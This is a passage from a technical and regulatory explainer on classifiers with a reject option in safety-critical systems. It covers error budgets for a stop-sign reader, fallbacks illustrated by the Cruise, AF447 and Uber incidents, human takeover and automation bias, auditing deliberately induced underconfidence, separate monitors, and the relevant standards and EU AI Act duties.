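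|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A designer who uses the wrong column can badly overestimate a classifier's safety. A residual error rate of 0.05% falls in the SIL 3 band for failure on demand. But at that rate, a car that passes ten stop signs an hour would misread 0.005 signs per hour, which is 500 times the weakest hourly limit. The classifier can't meet that limit alone, so the designer must rely on other protections.

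Suppose the designer allows sign reading to cause at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. (Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which has its own levels.) Half of this allowance is for misreadings of stop signs that the system accepts, and half is for rejections that lead to a dangerous failure.

1. Half the allowance is 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. With ten stop signs an hour, that is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per sign.
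2. A misread sign is dangerous only if another vehicle is crossing and the car's separate emergency brake fails to respond. If each has a probability of 1 in 100, one accepted error in 10,000 is dangerous.
3. The permitted residual error rate is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.05% of stop signs.
4. After a rejection, the car stops as it would at a stop sign. If one such stop in a million leads to a dangerous failure, such as a collision from behind, the system may reject 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁶ = 0.5 signs per hour.
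5. That is 5% of the ten signs, so coverage has to be at least 95%.

The probabilities in steps 2 and 4 are invented for the example, and a real designer would have to measure them under the relevant conditions. For instance, the designer would have to measure the emergency brake's failure rate at junctions where the classifier misreads the sign, because low sun could blind both the classifier and the brake if the brake also relies on a camera.

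The earlier classifier, which made 50 errors with confidence above 0.999, exceeds both limits at that threshold. Its residual error rate is 0.5%, ten times the limit, and it would reject about four signs an hour, eight times the limit. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because raising it adds rejections and lowering it adds errors.

The permitted number of rejections depends heavily on the fallback. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

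| Fallback | Dangerous outcomes per rejection | Permitted rejections per hour | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop as if at a stop sign | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Alert the driver | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 99.5% |
| Ignore the sign and drive on | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 99.95% |

A rejection is as dangerous as an accepted error if the car ignores the sign and drives on. Rejecting a prediction helps only if the rest of the system then does something safer.

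### Fallbacks on roads, railways and in the air

A road vehicle can often slow down or stop. Khokhar and colleagues argue that a sign classifier's occasional rejections are acceptable if it recognises the sign early enough for the car to brake or steer. However, Ferreira and colleagues warn that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway. The conditions that cause rejections can also make braking less effective. For example, snow that hides a sign also lengthens the braking distance, so designers learn little about rejections in winter from braking tests on dry roads.

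A fallback can cause harm if the system chooses it based on another classification that is also wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car then pulled over, as designed for that kind of crash, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres.

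Trains have a clearer safe state than cars, because signalling keeps other trains away from a stopped train, while nothing similar protects a car stopped on a highway. In traditional railway systems, components exchange messages in regular cycles, and the system treats a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty. Khokhar and colleagues think rejecting classifiers suit this design well, because repeated rejections would probably lead to a safe stop. But a train shouldn't stop just anywhere, since a burning train in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving until it is outside.

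An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its other systems have to keep working when a component rejects and gives no output. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot correctly rejected their conflicting readings and disconnected. The readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the confused pilots put the aircraft into a stall. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

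Some fallbacks lose less than a full stop would. Ferreira and colleagues describe several:

- take a closer look with a slower or higher-resolution sensor;
- switch to a backup sensor if the main one has failed;
- remove a known kind of noise, such as fog, from the image and classify it again;
- give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when the classifier can't choose between car and truck.

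These options suit different causes. A closer look may help with a distant sign but not with an object of an unknown class, because every known class is wrong for it. Ferreira and colleagues also describe switching to a simpler controller that doesn't use machine learning. This is difficult in a car that relies on cameras, because the simpler controller still needs the locations of pedestrians.

The designer has to test the fallback as part of the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. They also describe experiments that run the same simulated journeys with and without a monitor. This comparison can measure both the accidents that rejection prevents and those it causes.

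### When a person takes over

Handing a rejected case to a person works only if that person has enough time and attention. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of an automated car at 113 km/h. Drivers watching the road took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When drivers were reading, the median was 6.1 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. The drivers were under no time pressure, so they might respond faster in an emergency, but taking the wheel quickly doesn't mean the driver understands the situation.

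Rare rejections make this worse. In the stop-sign example, alerting the driver is acceptable only at most once every 20 hours. A driver who has had nothing to do for 20 hours is unlikely to be watching the road closely, so the assumed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could be far too low. Improving the classifier would make alerts even rarer, so the designer can't assume that the driver's performance stays the same.

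Frequent rejections can also overload a reviewer. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions an hour and rejects 12% of them, as in the first worked case. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each rejection, the 120 rejections take an hour. If fog doubles the rejection rate, an hour of unfinished work builds up every hour, and the reviewer has to hurry, leave cases waiting or accept the classifier's guesses. The limit on rejections therefore has to hold at the busiest times as well as on average.

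People also tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the worked case, a reviewer who sees the classifier's guess for a rejected input will see a wrong one 58% of the time.

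When a classifier rejects an input, it may be better to hide its prediction from the user. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that people identified animals in wildlife camera photographs more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred an image to them but weren't shown its prediction. The task involved little pressure and no risk of accidents, so the result may not apply to drivers, but it suggests an easy change for clinics and laboratories.

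### Repeated rejections

A car's camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, but a system that rejects one frame is more likely to reject the others, because they show the same sign, with the same dirt and in similar light. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of each sign, 10% of signs are dirty, and the system rejects 95% of the frames that show dirty signs and 2.8% of the others. It then rejects 12% of frames overall, and it rejects all ten frames for 6% of signs. If it rejected 12% of frames independently, it would reject all ten for only one sign in 1.6 billion.

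Each retry also gives the classifier another chance to make an error that the system accepts. Suppose a damaged sign has a 2% chance in each frame of producing a wrong prediction above the threshold. If the system accepts the first prediction that passes, and errors are independent across frames for a given sign, the probability of accepting an error over 20 frames is 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%. The limits on errors and rejections should therefore apply per sign rather than per frame, and the designer has to test the rule that combines the frames.

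Comparing successive frames can also reveal errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when a detected object keeps appearing and disappearing. Such a monitor could catch some overconfident errors, because a prediction that changes from frame to frame must be wrong at least part of the time, even if its scores are high. It can't catch an error that stays the same in every frame.

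A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved several of these problems. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and after each change it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. When it recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms, and it reduced needless braking but used up time that the fallback needed. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone.

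### Monitoring in use and the misuse of rejection

A rising rejection rate can reveal a distribution shift without any labels. If 1,000 cars each pass ten stop signs an hour and reject 5% of them, the fleet should reject about 500 signs an hour. If the rejections are roughly independent, the hourly count has a standard deviation of about 22, so a rise to 600 is detectable within an hour. A single car would reject only about five signs in ten hours, so the same change would take a long time to detect from its data alone.

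A steady rejection rate doesn't show that the accepted predictions are still right. In the earlier winter example, accuracy falls but every score stays at 0.8, so the rejection rate doesn't change. The operator therefore also has to label a random sample of accepted predictions.

Investigating an accident also requires records of accepted predictions. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A log of rejections wouldn't help, because the system accepted its prediction. The log therefore also has to include the input, score, threshold and classifier version for accepted predictions, at least those made shortly before an incident.

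An organisation can also use rejection to deny people a service while appearing cautious. Rabanser and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show how a bank, for example, could train a network to be unsure about certain applicants on purpose. The training leaves the predicted class unchanged but lowers its score. In one version, the new target for the correct class is

ε + (1 − ε)/K,

where K is the number of classes and ε is a small positive number. With two classes and ε = 0.15, the target is 0.575. The network still correctly predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, so its accuracy doesn't fall. But a threshold of 0.8 rejects the prediction, and the bank can tell the applicant that the computer was uncertain.

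The defence starts with checking calibration. If 95% of predictions with a score of 0.575 are right, those scores are 37.5 points too low. An auditor who looks only at ECE could miss this, because a targeted group that makes up 2% of applicants adds just 0.75 points to it. The auditor therefore has to check each range of scores separately, using data that include the targeted people. The bank may also refuse to reveal its model, or show the auditor a different one. Rabanser's thesis combines the audit with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the bank prove it used its real model in the calculation without revealing the model's parameters.

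A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, since many ordinary networks are underconfident. A bank could also leave the confidence scores unchanged and never review the rejected applications. An auditor should therefore compare rejection rates between groups and check how long rejected applicants wait for a decision.

### Integrated or separate monitors

A designer can train the reject option as part of the classifier, as in SelectiveNet, or add a separate monitor. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can improve performance on a specific task, but they favour a separate monitor in practice. With an integrated design, any change to the rejection mechanism requires retraining the whole model. Many developers start from an existing open-source model, which they would have to retrain to add an integrated reject option. A separate team of safety experts can build an external monitor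 later and may notice problems that the classifier's developers missed.

Scholz and colleagues tested a monitor, a second network trained to recognise images that a particular classifier handles poorly. To train it, they ran the classifier on new labelled images and marked every image on which its loss was above a limit. The monitor doesn't use the classifier's score, so it could in principle reject wrong predictions that have very high scores.

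On pictures of clothing, with a loss limit of 0.1, the monitor rejected 37% of the 10,000 test images. The number of accepted errors fell from 1,196 to 208, a residual error rate of 2.1%. The softmax threshold described earlier rejected fewer images (29%) and accepted slightly fewer errors (1.9%), so the monitor used alone was worse than the threshold, at least at this setting. The monitor would still be useful if it rejected many of the errors that the threshold accepts, so the two should be tested together.

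A separate monitor also has drawbacks. Scholz and colleagues set aside 17% to 20% of the training images for theirs, which left fewer for the classifier. A monitor that has learned one classifier's weaknesses may no longer fit once that classifier is retrained, so the monitor has to be retrained and tested too. A monitor that uses only the input avoids this dependence, but Ferreira and colleagues note that it can't easily predict which inputs a particular network will get wrong.

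The shared errors described earlier are a reason to build a safety component as a separate monitor with its own sensor or a simple rule that engineers can verify. An integrated reject option can still be useful for removing ordinary low-confidence errors with little extra effort, as long as the designer doesn't count it as independent protection.

### What the technical standards cover

IEC 61508 defines numerical bands for failures but has no established method for showing that a neural network meets them. The bands mainly concern random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods according to the safety integrity level (SIL), and its 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

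Newer documents deal with machine learning directly, though many only give guidance. Khokhar and colleagues quote ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthy AI, as calling for diagnostic measures that handle abnormal behaviour and bring the system to a secure state. Rejection with a fallback fits this description, but a technical report doesn't impose requirements.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A classifier that decides when to brake belongs to the first group, and a laser monitor that can override a classifier belongs to the second. The second arrangement is easier to justify because engineers can apply existing methods to the monitor. A follow-up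 specification, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements in May 2024, and the part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken processor. A network that misreads a dirty sign may be working as designed, and ISO 21448, from 2022, addresses such cases. It classifies driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. It also covers monitoring after release. Scholz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was still no suitable standard for assessing the safety of neural networks in cars. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, partly fills this gap with guidance on training data, safety arguments and monitoring for AI in road vehicles.

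In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. Under this guidance, applicants should define the conditions in which a system may operate, monitor whether its inputs stay within them, and tell the crew how much they can rely on an output. None of these documents sets a general confidence threshold or maximum rejection rate, which is sensible because both depend on the classifier and its fallback.

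### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, and the definition of a safety component partly determines which systems those are. Under the Act as amended in 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a part is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A safety wrapper meets the first condition by design, and a sign classifier can meet the second.

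Systems that only provide convenience or improve performance don't count as safety components. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines the intended purpose. A carmaker might therefore describe a sign reader as driver assistance, but the system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. It is less clear whether an ordinary misclassification is a "failure or malfunctioning", since the network may be working as designed. Trade union officials Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

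Two articles contain most of the duties relevant to rejection. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rules on accuracy and robustness. Providers have to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient to errors as possible, and they may use backup or fail-safe plans to do so. For a classifier that can reject, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the coverage. A provider could describe the classifier in the first worked case as 90% accurate without rejection, as 96.6% accurate on accepted predictions or as giving a correct answer for 85% of inputs.

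The human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* call for awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. People in charge must also be able to overrule the system and stop it in a safe state. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act doesn't adequately address how a system's design and setting cause this bias. The mammogram results support that criticism, because even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives safely interrupting a system when it operates outside set boundaries as one example of a technical solution. The Act doesn't require a confidence score or a reject option.

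None of these duties applied yet in December 2026, and for many vehicles and machines they won't apply directly. The table shows the position under the amended Act.

| Use of the safety component | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk critical infrastructure, such as water supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices | Yes, though the Commission may limit duties that overlap with existing law | 2 August 2028 |
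| Machinery, such as forklifts | No, the Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation | By August 2028, according to Ståhl and Romani |
| Cars and aircraft | No, future rules for these products have to take the Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

The clause on machinery is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 108* and *Article 109* contain the clauses for aircraft and motor vehicles. The stop-sign classifier in a car therefore falls under vehicle law, and the AI Act affects it only through rules the Commission makes under that law.

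Manufacturers also lack agreed ways to show that they comply. Harmonised standards would give them a presumption of conformity, but the organisations responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Ståhl and Romani add that standards can't create protections for workers that the law doesn't guarantee.
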